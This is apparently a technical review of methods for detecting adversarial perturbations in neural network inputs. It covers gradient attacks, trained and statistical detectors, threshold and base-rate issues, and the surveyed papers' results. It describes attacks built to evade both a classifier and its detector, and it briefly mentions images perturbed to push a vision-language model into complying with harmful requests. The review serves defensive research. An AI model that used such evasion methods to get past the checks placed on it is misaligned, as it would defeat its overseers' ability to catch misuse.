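# Detecting adversarial perturbations in neural network inputs with trained classifiers and statistical tests

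## What a detector has to do and how its success is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early demonstrations on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, and much of the research that followed dealt with image classifiers. A detector is a procedure that labels an input, or a batch of inputs, as natural or adversarial, preferably before anyone acts on the network's answer. Researchers developed most detection methods on images and later adapted them to text and language model prompts.

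### The classifier and the attack

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture supplies one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour picture supplies three. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, a layer computes

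$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad h_0 = x,$$

where $x$ is the image and training has fixed the weights $A_i$ and constants $b_i$. The numbers $h_i$ are the network's activations, and many detectors work on them instead of on the pixels. At the end stands one number per class, the logit $Z(x)_k$. A last function, softmax, turns the logits into positive class scores that add up to one, and the classifier's answer $C(x)$ is the class with the highest score.

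Take a natural input $x$, meaning one that nobody made in order to deceive. An adversarial example is a second input $x'$ for which

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \neq C(x).$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make under the rules of the experiment. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of image detectors, uses essentially this definition. The definition makes sense only if the classifier labels the original input $x$ correctly. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the classifier should output.

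A budget must specify how distance is measured. The $L_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_j (x'_j - x_j)^2}$. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number, $\max_j |x'_j - x_j|$, so an $L_\infty$ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. The $L_0$ distance counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Under a common $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker who changes every number by the full amount moves the image by about 1.74 in $L_2$. An $L_2$ budget of 1.74 would also permit turning one black pixel fully white, which the $L_\infty$ budget forbids, so results under the two distances are not interchangeable. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance matches human perception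 perfectly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum $w^\top x$ to explain why such small changes matter. If the attacker shifts each of the $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For the image above, that is about 96 times the average weight, although no input changed by more than 0.031. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that classifiers fail far more often on adversarial examples than on images with much larger random noise. A detector therefore has to do more than measure how noisy an image is.

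The experiments often use three image sets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels square. ImageNet is much larger and harder, with photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 images in its validation set alone.

The attacks that researchers use to test image detectors mostly rely on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's error changes as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes it once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

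$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)),$$

where $\ell(x,y)$ is the error measured against the correct label $y$. The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes many small steps of this kind and after each one trims the result back into the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it begins at a random point within the budget and may restart several times.

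Other attacks search for a change that is as small as possible. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), ranks parts of the image by their influence on the answer and keeps the number of altered pixels low. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as if it were linear near the image and steps towards the closest boundary between classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

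$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as the logit of the target class $t$ overtakes the others, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ therefore yields images that the classifier misclassifies with more confidence. The constant $c$ balances the two terms.

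The fast gradient sign method and JSMA are weak tests of a detector. Carlini and Wagner point out that the fast gradient sign method was meant "to be *fast*, rather than optimal". The basic iterative method, which repeats that method's single step, is stronger, and DeepFool finds smaller changes than the one-step method does. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are the strong ones on this list. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 92.49% of natural images correctly, 25.75% after the fast gradient sign method and none after PGD, at a budget of 8/255. The same classifier still labelled 47.17% correctly after the Carlini-Wagner attack, which probably reflects the attack's settings more than its potential, so a test that uses a strong attack is not necessarily a strong test.

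### Why detect, and what happens next

Researchers first tried the obvious remedy, a classifier that labels perturbed images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. On MNIST this cut the error rate on fast-gradient images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the retrained network's average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%. Many later defences failed against stronger attacks. Training on adversarial examples remains one of the better options, though it requires extra computation and usually loses some accuracy on natural images. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still listed building a classifier that is both accurate and resistant to attack as an open problem.

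Detecting an adversarial input looks like a smaller task than classifying it correctly, because the detector only has to decide whether someone has tampered with the picture, not what the picture shows. Its designer can also often leave the existing classifier unchanged. These advantages matter only if the system can respond sensibly to a flagged input. The simplest response is to reject it. Rejection suits a login screen, where the user can try again, better than a moving car, which still needs an answer and would have to fall back on another sensor or a cautious default.

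A person can also take over the decision. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords) that passes the inputs it is unsure of to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used the optimisation methods above, so a detector tuned to PGD might have helped little.

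A statistical test can also judge a batch of inputs together, by checking whether they come from the same distribution as a reference set of natural inputs. Differences too slight to detect in any single image can add up to clear evidence across many. However, the test does not identify which inputs are adversarial, and a single adversarial image among hundreds of natural ones will barely change the result. Error rates for batches are not directly comparable with error rates for single inputs, because they count batches rather than images.

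An adversarial input also differs from an unusual one. A photograph taken in fog may look unlike anything in the training data, but nobody made it to deceive. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) use intent to distinguish research on natural distribution shift, which assumes no adversary, from adversarial machine learning, which deals with worst-case or malicious changes. Many detectors measure unusualness as a proxy for tampering. They can therefore raise false alarms on inputs like the fog photograph and miss adversarial perturbations whose statistics look ordinary.

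How hard an attacker will look for one depends on what the attacker knows. The standard division into three levels comes from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, who adapted it from earlier work:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its makers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
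- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the classifier and the detector with all their parameters, and can search for an input that gets past both.

These levels describe how much the attacker knows about the detector. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" often refer only to knowledge of the classifier, and a zero-knowledge attacker may know all of the classifier's weights. An evaluation described as white-box may therefore have tested only the easiest of the three cases for the detector. An evaluation is adaptive when the attacker takes the detector into account.

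### Error rates and the threshold

Most detectors produce a score $s(x)$, higher for inputs that look more adversarial, and flag the input when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A detector's performance at a given threshold is measured by its true positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of natural inputs it flags.

The designer usually fixes the second number and measures the first. In the notation of Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, a study of detectors for language-model prompts, one collects a set $C$ of harmless inputs, chooses a tolerable false positive rate $\alpha$, and sets

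$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores lies. With 10,000 natural images and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold sits where 500 of them score higher. The promise of 5% holds for inputs like those in $C$. If the natural inputs change, the threshold stays where it was and the false positive rate moves.

The true positive rate also depends on which images count as adversarial, and the same detector can have noticeably different rates under different conventions. Kurakin and colleagues call every image that an attack produces "adversarial", whether or not it fools the classifier. Under the stricter definition above, about a quarter of the fast-gradient images in *A Few Large Shifts* were not adversarial examples, since the classifier still labelled them correctly. Some authors count only successful attacks,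 as *Learning to Verify* (2026) does when it reports detection at a 5% false positive rate.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more natural inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. *A Few Large Shifts* gives four points on such a curve for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, tested on fast-gradient images. The last column gives the share of natural images that the classifier and detector together handled correctly.

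| False positive rate | True positive rate | Natural images handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.84% | 88.71% |
| 10% | 94.13% | 84.52% |
| 25% | 99.21% | 71.60% |
| 50% | 99.94% | 48.80% |

Raising this system's detection rate from 94% to 99% lowers its ordinary accuracy by about 13 percentage points, a loss few operators would accept to guard against a rare threat.

Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can mislead when used to judge a single detector. Suppose that 98% of natural inputs score below every adversarial input, and the remaining 2% score above every adversarial input.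 The AUC is 0.98, but an operator who tolerates only 1% false positives must set the threshold among those top natural scores, and the detector then catches no adversarial inputs. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate and treat the AUC as a supplement.

### When attacks are rare

How low is low enough depends on how often attacks occur. Let 1,000,000 inputs arrive, of which 100 are adversarial, and let the detector have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 adversarial inputs. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 natural ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,089 alarms, 90 are right, or 0.9%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, the share of alarms that are right is

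$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Almost 99% of the same detector's alarms are right on a test set that is half natural and half adversarial. Such test sets are common. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which studies models that process images together with text, uses one with a threshold set for 2% false positives and reports precision, the share of alarms that are right. Precision measured on an even mixture is a poor guide to precision on a stream in which attacks are rare.

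The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector checks its input. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) describes a monitor for a surgical robot that checks a new stretch of signal every 227 milliseconds, or about 15,850 times an hour. A false positive rate of 1% would mean about 158 false alarms an hour.

Detection is easier in systems where an earlier stage has already discarded most of the harmless traffic. Among the phishing detector's 4,600 uncertain inputs, 100 of which were adversarial, the 90%-and-1% detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, which an analyst could check in a day or so. In the stream of a million, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for even half of its alarms to be correct. The standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets have 10,000 images each, so that rate would mean less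 than one false alarm per set, and an experiment on either could hardly confirm it.

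## Training a classifier to recognise perturbed inputs

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a second classifier to tell adversarial inputs from natural ones. Attacks on a known network take little compute, so a researcher can make an adversarial copy of every natural image, label both sets and use them as training data. Three groups published versions of this method in 2017, and many detectors from 2025 and 2026 still use it.

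### The procedure

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, proceed as follows:

1. Train the classifier on natural images in the usual way.
2. Attack the classifier with every training image in turn, which yields one adversarial copy per image.
3. Label the natural images 0 and the copies 1. The new training set is twice the size of the old one and evenly split.
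4. Freeze the classifier's weights.
5. Train the detector to output a number $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the input is adversarial.

The last step minimises the cross-entropy between this estimate and the label $y$:

$$J_{\mathrm{det}}(x, y) = -\,y \log p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)\big).$$

For an adversarial image, the loss is about 0.05 if the detector outputs 0.95 and about 3 if it outputs 0.05, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Freezing the classifier's weights preserves its accuracy on natural images and keeps the training data valid. The attack computed each adversarial image for those weights, and a changed network might no longer misclassify it.

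Step 2 requires the designer to choose a particular attack and budget. The detector learns whatever separates the copies made with that attack from their originals, and other attacks may not leave the same trace. Some copies also fail to fool the classifier. In one of the 2017 experiments, the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 15% of the attacked test images correctly.

### Three designs from 2017

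Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, fed the image itself to a separate binary network. An operator can put such a detector in front of an existing system without changing the classifier. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the detector correctly labelled at least 99% of natural images and practically all fast-gradient images. In every experiment, the detection rate was close to either 100% or zero. The detector still depends partly on the classifier, because its adversarial training images come from attacks on one particular network. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) therefore lists it, alongside extra-class and intermediate-feature detectors, as a method that relies on the classifier.

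Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small convolutional network that branches off the classifier at a chosen layer and takes that layer's activations as input. For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, and it labelled 91.3% of natural test images correctly. They tested the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and DeepFool, the last two in both an $L_\infty$ and an $L_2$ version. The $L_\infty$ budgets for the first two methods ranged from 1 to 4 levels on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, at most half the common budget of 8/255.

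Metzen and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on a test set that paired each natural image with its adversarial copy, so guessing would score 50%. The detector exceeded 80% for every attack setting that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for every setting that pushed it below 10%. Larger perturbation budgets generally did more damage but were easier to detect. DeepFool gave the attacker the best trade-off between damage and detectability, and the fast gradient sign method gave the worst. These are good results for changes that no human observer could see, but a detector with 80% accuracy would wrongly flag one natural image in five if its errors fell equally on natural and adversarial images.

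The best layer for attaching the detector depended on the attack. Against the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, the detector worked best at a middle layer, where the network has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the full spatial resolution. Against DeepFool, a later layer worked better. A designer who does not know which attack to expect therefore cannot pick one layer that is best for all of them.

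A second experiment used larger images, from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and a different type of pretrained network (VGG16). Detection accuracy was at least 85% in all settings except one. For the $L_2$ version of the basic iterative method with a budget of 400, the detector did no better than chance. If the images were VGG16's usual 224 by 224 pixels, that budget, spread evenly, would change each colour value by about one level out of 255. Yet a detector trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 recognised the budget-400 images with 78% accuracy, so the smaller perturbations were detectable even though training on them had failed. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the optimisation got stuck. A detector's failure is therefore weak evidence that an attack is undetectable.

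Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, merged the classifier and detector into one network. A digit classifier with ten outputs, for example, gets an eleventh for adversarial inputs. Because the detector is part of the classifier, the classifier cannot be kept frozen while the detector is trained. Grosse and colleagues first trained an ordinary network and attacked it. They then trained a new network on batches of two thirds natural and one third adversarial images, and attacked it directly to see whether it had learned to recognise adversarial inputs. The paper also proposes a test for whole batches of inputs.

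When attacked, such a network may put the image in the extra class, still give the correct label, or output a wrong digit. The attack succeeds only in the last case. On MNIST, the three outcomes occurred in the following shares.

| Attack | Put in the extra class | Labelled correctly | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, budget 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Fast gradient, budget 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
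| Fast gradient, budget 0.4 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |

The fast-gradient results are weaker than they look because the perturbation budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and noticeably alters most of the picture. JSMA, which leaves most pixels unchanged, still succeeded about one time in six.

In return, accuracy on natural digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, so the error rate rose by at least half, from 0.8% to between 1.2% and 2.0%. About 0.5% of natural test images were assigned to the extra class. The original network may have misread some of these anyway, since Grosse and colleagues observed that, after training on JSMA images, many errors on natural images had moved from a wrong digit to the extra class.

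The method did less well outside image data. On DREBIN, a collection of malicious and harmless Android apps, the extra class did not make the network robust to JSMA, but it raised the average number of features an attacker had to alter from 2.3 to 5.8. On a small medical data set, logistic regression with an extra class misclassified 87.2% of fast-gradient inputs at the largest perturbation size, while a small neural network misclassified 0.7%. Grosse and colleagues attributed the difference to the limited capacity of logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes.

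### From one budget or attack to another

The detection rates above all come from tests that resemble the training data. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 using a fast-gradient budget of 0.03 and tested it at several budgets. It flagged 99.97% of adversarial images at 0.03 and all of them at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01. Metzen and colleagues found a less extreme version of this asymmetry on both of their image sets. Detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones, but the reverse was mostly not true.

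Perturbations with a budget of 0.01 can be detected. This budget equals about 2.5 levels out of 255, within the range where Metzen and colleagues trained their detectors successfully. Geometry more likely explains why a detector can miss attacks weaker than those it was trained on. A detector trained on weak perturbations must place its boundary close to the natural images, so stronger perturbations in the same direction also fall on the correct side. If the training perturbations are strong, there is a wide gap between the natural and perturbed images, and a boundary anywhere in that gap gives a low training loss. Weaker attacks can then fall on the natural side.

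This suggests training at the smallest perturbation budget that still causes misclassification. Doing so is risky, however, because on ImageNet the detector learned nothing from the small budget but something useful from the large one. Starting with large perturbations and reducing them during training might avoid the problem, though Metzen and colleagues did not try it.

Transfer between different attacks is less regular. Metzen and colleagues tested every detector on every attack for the ten ImageNet classes. Each row of the table below gives one detector's accuracies on an even mixture of natural and adversarial images.

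| Trained on | Fast gradient | Iterative, $L_\infty$ | Iterative, $L_2$ | DeepFool, $L_2$ | DeepFool, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative, $L_\infty$ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, $L_2$ | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool, $L_2$ | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool, $L_\infty$ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

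Detectors transfer well between similar attacks. A detector trained on the fast gradient sign method loses little on its iterated $L_\infty$ version, and vice versa. The iterative $L_2$ detector is the best of all on its own attack but close to useless on fast-gradient images. The two DeepFool detectors do well on all the attacks, which fits the paper's summary that detectors transfer from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

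On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool generalised poorly to the other attacks, while detectors trained on the iterative method did relatively well on DeepFool. Training on the strongest attack is therefore only a reasonable first guess.

The evidence also conflicts on whether detection transfers between the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, which alter images in very different ways. Gong and colleagues found no useful transfer in either direction, but Grosse and colleagues found it from JSMA to the fast gradient sign method. Their network trained on JSMA images put 77% of fast-gradient images in the extra class at a budget of 0.1 and 96.6% at 0.275, whereas a network trained on fast-gradient images detected only 9.6% of JSMA images. The two groups used different detector designs. Grosse and colleagues also let JSMA alter up to 200 of the 784 pixels during training, which may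 have taught their network to react to widespread changes.

Gong and colleagues fixed the failure by training on both attacks together, after which their detector exceeded 99% on each. They compare this to a CIFAR-10 classifier that cannot read house numbers until its training data include some. The comparison is apt and rather discouraging, because a defender can only train on attacks that are already known.

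Metzen and colleagues suggest that a trained detector can work because strong adversarial examples move away from the natural images in particular directions, towards a nearby boundary between classes, and the detector can learn these directions. Many different perturbations would fool the same classifier, so this requires the attack to choose among them consistently. They expected an attack with enough randomness in its choices to be harder to detect, and left its development to future work.

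### An attacker who optimises against both networks

In the experiments of Metzen and colleagues so far, the attacker took only the classifier into account. They then combined the two aims of a perfect-knowledge attacker, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, in a joint cost, which the attacker maximises:

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\mathrm{cls}}(x, y_{\mathrm{true}}) + \sigma\,J_{\mathrm{det}}(x, 1).$$

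The first part grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The second is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial", which grows as $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ falls. $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. At $\sigma = 0$ this is an ordinary attack on the classifier. At $\sigma = 1$ the attacker tries only to evade the detector, and can do so by leaving a natural image unchanged. Metzen and colleagues therefore counted only images that the classifier misclassified.

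Their attack extends the basic iterative method. Each step moves every colour value by

$$\alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{cls}}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{det}})\right]$$

and then trims the image back into the budget. With $\alpha = 0.25$ levels and $\sigma = 0.3$, a value moves by 0.25 where the two gradients have the same sign. Where they differ, it moves by only 0.10, still in the direction that harms the classifier. The attack thus concentrates its changes where they serve both aims.

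This defeated the ordinary detector. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of one level out of 255, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance at $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Evading the detector made the attack only slightly less damaging to the classifier.

To harden the detector, Metzen and colleagues generated adversarial images during training. The procedure alters each image in a small batch with probability one half, using the joint attack against the current detector with $\sigma$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because the detector keeps changing, the same image yields a different adversarial copy each time the procedure alters it. Training converged without careful tuning, although it could have cycled, with the detector forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. The hardened detector kept an accuracy above 70% for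 every value of $\sigma$.

An accuracy of 70% is well above chance, but the detector is still weak. On an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs, that accuracy with a false positive rate of 5% would mean a true positive rate of 45%. The test also used the same attack as the training, at one very small perturbation size, and only on CIFAR-10.

Metzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. Hardening may reduce the number of images that fool both networks, or it may scatter those images so irregularly that a gradient-based attack has trouble finding them. Only the first would protect against an attacker with a better search method.

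The other two groups also tested attackers who knew about the detector, but with weaker attacks. Gong and colleagues used the detector's gradient to perturb both natural images and images that were already adversarial. The detector still flagged all of the adversarial images, and it flagged nearly all of the natural ones. They concluded that the detector was robust, but it may only have been reacting to traces of a gradient step, whatever the step was for. An attack that balances fooling the classifier against fooling the detector, as the joint cost does, is a harder test.

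Grosse and colleagues had in a sense already attacked their detector, because it is an extra class in the classifier they attacked. They also tested an attacker who trains a substitute network on the same data and transfers adversarial images from it. When the substitute lacked the extra class, their network put 97% of JSMA images in that class and misclassified 2.7%. It put only 55.7% of fast-gradient images with a budget of 0.1 in the extra class, but it labelled another 42.7% correctly, so only 1.6% of these attacks succeeded despite the low detection rate. Neither attack searched for the smallest change that would avoid the extra class, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks based on such optimisation succeed. Carlini and Wagner later evaded all three designs in independent tests.

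*GAT* (2019) nevertheless applies hardened training to a set of detectors, one per class. The detector for "cat", for example, learns to separate natural cat pictures from perturbed pictures of everything else. This task is narrower than recognising perturbations in general, because the detector only has to judge whether an image classified as a cat is natural. The paper claims that the method withstands attackers who know the whole system, as long as their perturbations stay within a stated limit.

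### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused more on generalisation and reuse. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went back to detection from the image alone, but replaced the large network with 51 hand-designed measurements and a classifier of 1,000 to 30,000 parameters. Nine measurements describe how the image's energy is distributed between coarse and fine detail, and 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes. Two more summarise edges and texture, and the last is the image's distance from a reference set of natural images. The classifier is a support vector machine, a small neural network or XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The first two groups of measurements contributed most to the decisions, which fits with the tendency of perturbations to add fine-grained variation.

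Yang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. XGBoost was 99.5% to 99.85% accurate when the training and test attacks were the same, and averaged 95.2% across different attacks. According to the paper's text, DAmageNet was used only for testing, but its results include detectors trained on DAmageNet.

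When the XGBoost detector was tested on attacks it had not been trained on, it lost accuracy but still ranked nearly all adversarial images above the natural ones. Trained on Carlini-Wagner images, it classified 89.8% of the DAmageNet test set correctly, with an AUC of 0.993. Trained on PGD images and tested on Carlini-Wagner images, it had an accuracy of 91.6% and an AUC of 0.998. The loss therefore came mostly from a threshold that no longer fitted, and resetting the threshold on natural images could probably recover much of the lost accuracy. This failure is milder than the one Gong and colleagues saw at small budgets.

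Yang and colleagues tested only zero-knowledge attackers, not attackers who try to keep the 51 measurements normal, so their results provide little evidence about deliberate evasion. Their proof that natural and adversarial images are linearly separable constructs a new dividing line for each pair of images. Such a line exists between any two distinct points, and the proof does not establish that one line works for all images. A detector this sensitive to image statistics could also pick up differences in resizing or file compression between the natural and adversarial sets, so the experiment depends on processing both sets identically.

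Yang and colleagues also tested their detector on images perturbed to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Accuracy was 86.8% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and rose to 98.2% with no limit. These budgets are at least twice the common one. As in the 2017 results, larger perturbations were easier to detect.

*Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a case from particle physics in which the natural inputs shifted between training and use. The researchers trained a detector on clean and adversarial simulated collision events, then applied it to real, untampered measurements. At strict decision thresholds, the detector accepted only about 80% of clean events, and some of the real events it rejected were ordinary data. Physicists train on simulations because they know the right answer for each simulated event, but the detector's false positive rate on those events may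 not hold for real ones.

Other detectors replace hand-designed measurements with the features of a pretrained encoder, a network already trained for other purposes to turn images into useful lists of numbers. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) cites BEYOND, a 2024 method, as an example. BEYOND's encoder is self-supervised, meaning it learned from images without human labels. The method compares the encoder's features for an input with those for slightly altered copies of it, and looks for relations between them that would be unusual for a natural image. Because the encoder is separate from the classifier, such a detector depends less on the classifier's activations.

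A detector that does use those activations becomes obsolete when the operator replaces the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried to carry the detector over. They summarise the old network's activations at four depths as four lists of 128 numbers. A small graph network, which repeatedly mixes the four lists according to their similarity, then computes the probability that the input is adversarial. To move to a new classifier, they freeze this graph network and train only the part that translates the new activations into the form it expects. Each translated list $v^{\mathrm{new}}$ receives a small correction, computed with the help of the old network's list $v^{\mathrm{old}}$ for the same image:

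$$\tilde v = v^{\mathrm{new}} + 0.1 \tanh\big(R(v^{\mathrm{new}}, v^{\mathrm{old}})\big),$$

where $R$ is a small trained network. Since $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, no entry can shift by more than 0.1.

Training used only PGD with ten steps and a budget of 8/255, aimed at the classifier. The tests used four attacks at the same budget: the fast gradient sign method, PGD with twenty steps, a longer PGD variant with adaptive step sizes, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. All four were designed with knowledge of the detector, to fool both it and the classifier. Across three image sets and three pairs of networks, a detector transferred from one network to another had an average AUC of 0.877, against 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The gain was largest for house numbers (0.938 against 0.819). With only 1% of the training data for the new network, the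 detector trained from scratch did better (0.789 against 0.764).

Reusing the old detector without adaptation gave an AUC of 0.299. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the two networks' activations, but the mismatch alone should leave the AUC near 0.5. A value well below that means that adversarial images usually scored as more natural than natural ones, as one would expect when an attacker lowers the score of a detector that carries little information. The successful version must run every input through both the old and the new classifier, so an operator who replaced the old network to save computation would lose that saving.

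At a fixed threshold, the transferred detector's accuracy was 70.8%. This is close to the figure for the hardened detector of 2017, but the two are not comparable because this test used different attacks and a perturbation budget eight times as large. The test also weighted the classifier's and the detector's losses equally throughout. Metzen and colleagues had varied the weighting, and their unhardened detector came close to chance only at particular values. The attacks on the transferred detector reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%, so an attacker could have accepted a smaller reduction and put more weight on evading the detector.

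## Scoring a single input by the statistics of its features

Because trained detectors often fail on attacks that were missing from their training data, many researchers instead choose a statistic that should differ between natural and adversarial inputs. They compute it for natural images and flag any later input whose value is extreme by comparison. The statistic may come from the pixels, the network's activations or how the class scores respond to a small change in the input. Each choice rests on an assumption about what adversarial perturbations do to an image.

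Several of these methods overlap with trained detectors. They compute many numbers per image and combine them by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, using weights fitted on adversarial examples.

### Principal components of the image

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a collection of images and finds the directions in which they vary most. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so the leading components describe broad patterns of light and colour. The last components describe fine pixel-to-pixel variation, of which natural images contain very little. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, assumed that adversarial images put abnormal weight on these last components. Their score is

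$$s(x) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{c_k}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}, \dots, \frac{c_n}{\sqrt{\lambda_n}}\right),$$

where $c_j$ is the image's coefficient on component $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of that coefficient among natural images. Dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, a step called whitening, puts all coefficients on the same scale. A perturbation that spreads evenly over the components is then barely noticeable in the early ones but stands out in the late ones.

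The calculation starts at the 700th of 784 components for MNIST, the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and the 10,000th of 12,288 for Tiny-ImageNet. It needs no adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUC of 100% for fast-gradient images on all three datasets. For an iterative attack, the AUC was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Carlini and Wagner traced the MNIST result to the edges of the images. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels of natural images are almost always exactly zero. As a result, the last 74 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. All 74 are among the 85 that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured. An attack usually makes the border pixels slightly positive, and whitening divides the coefficients of these components by nearly zero, which probably explains why every fast-gradient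 digit scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the natural average.

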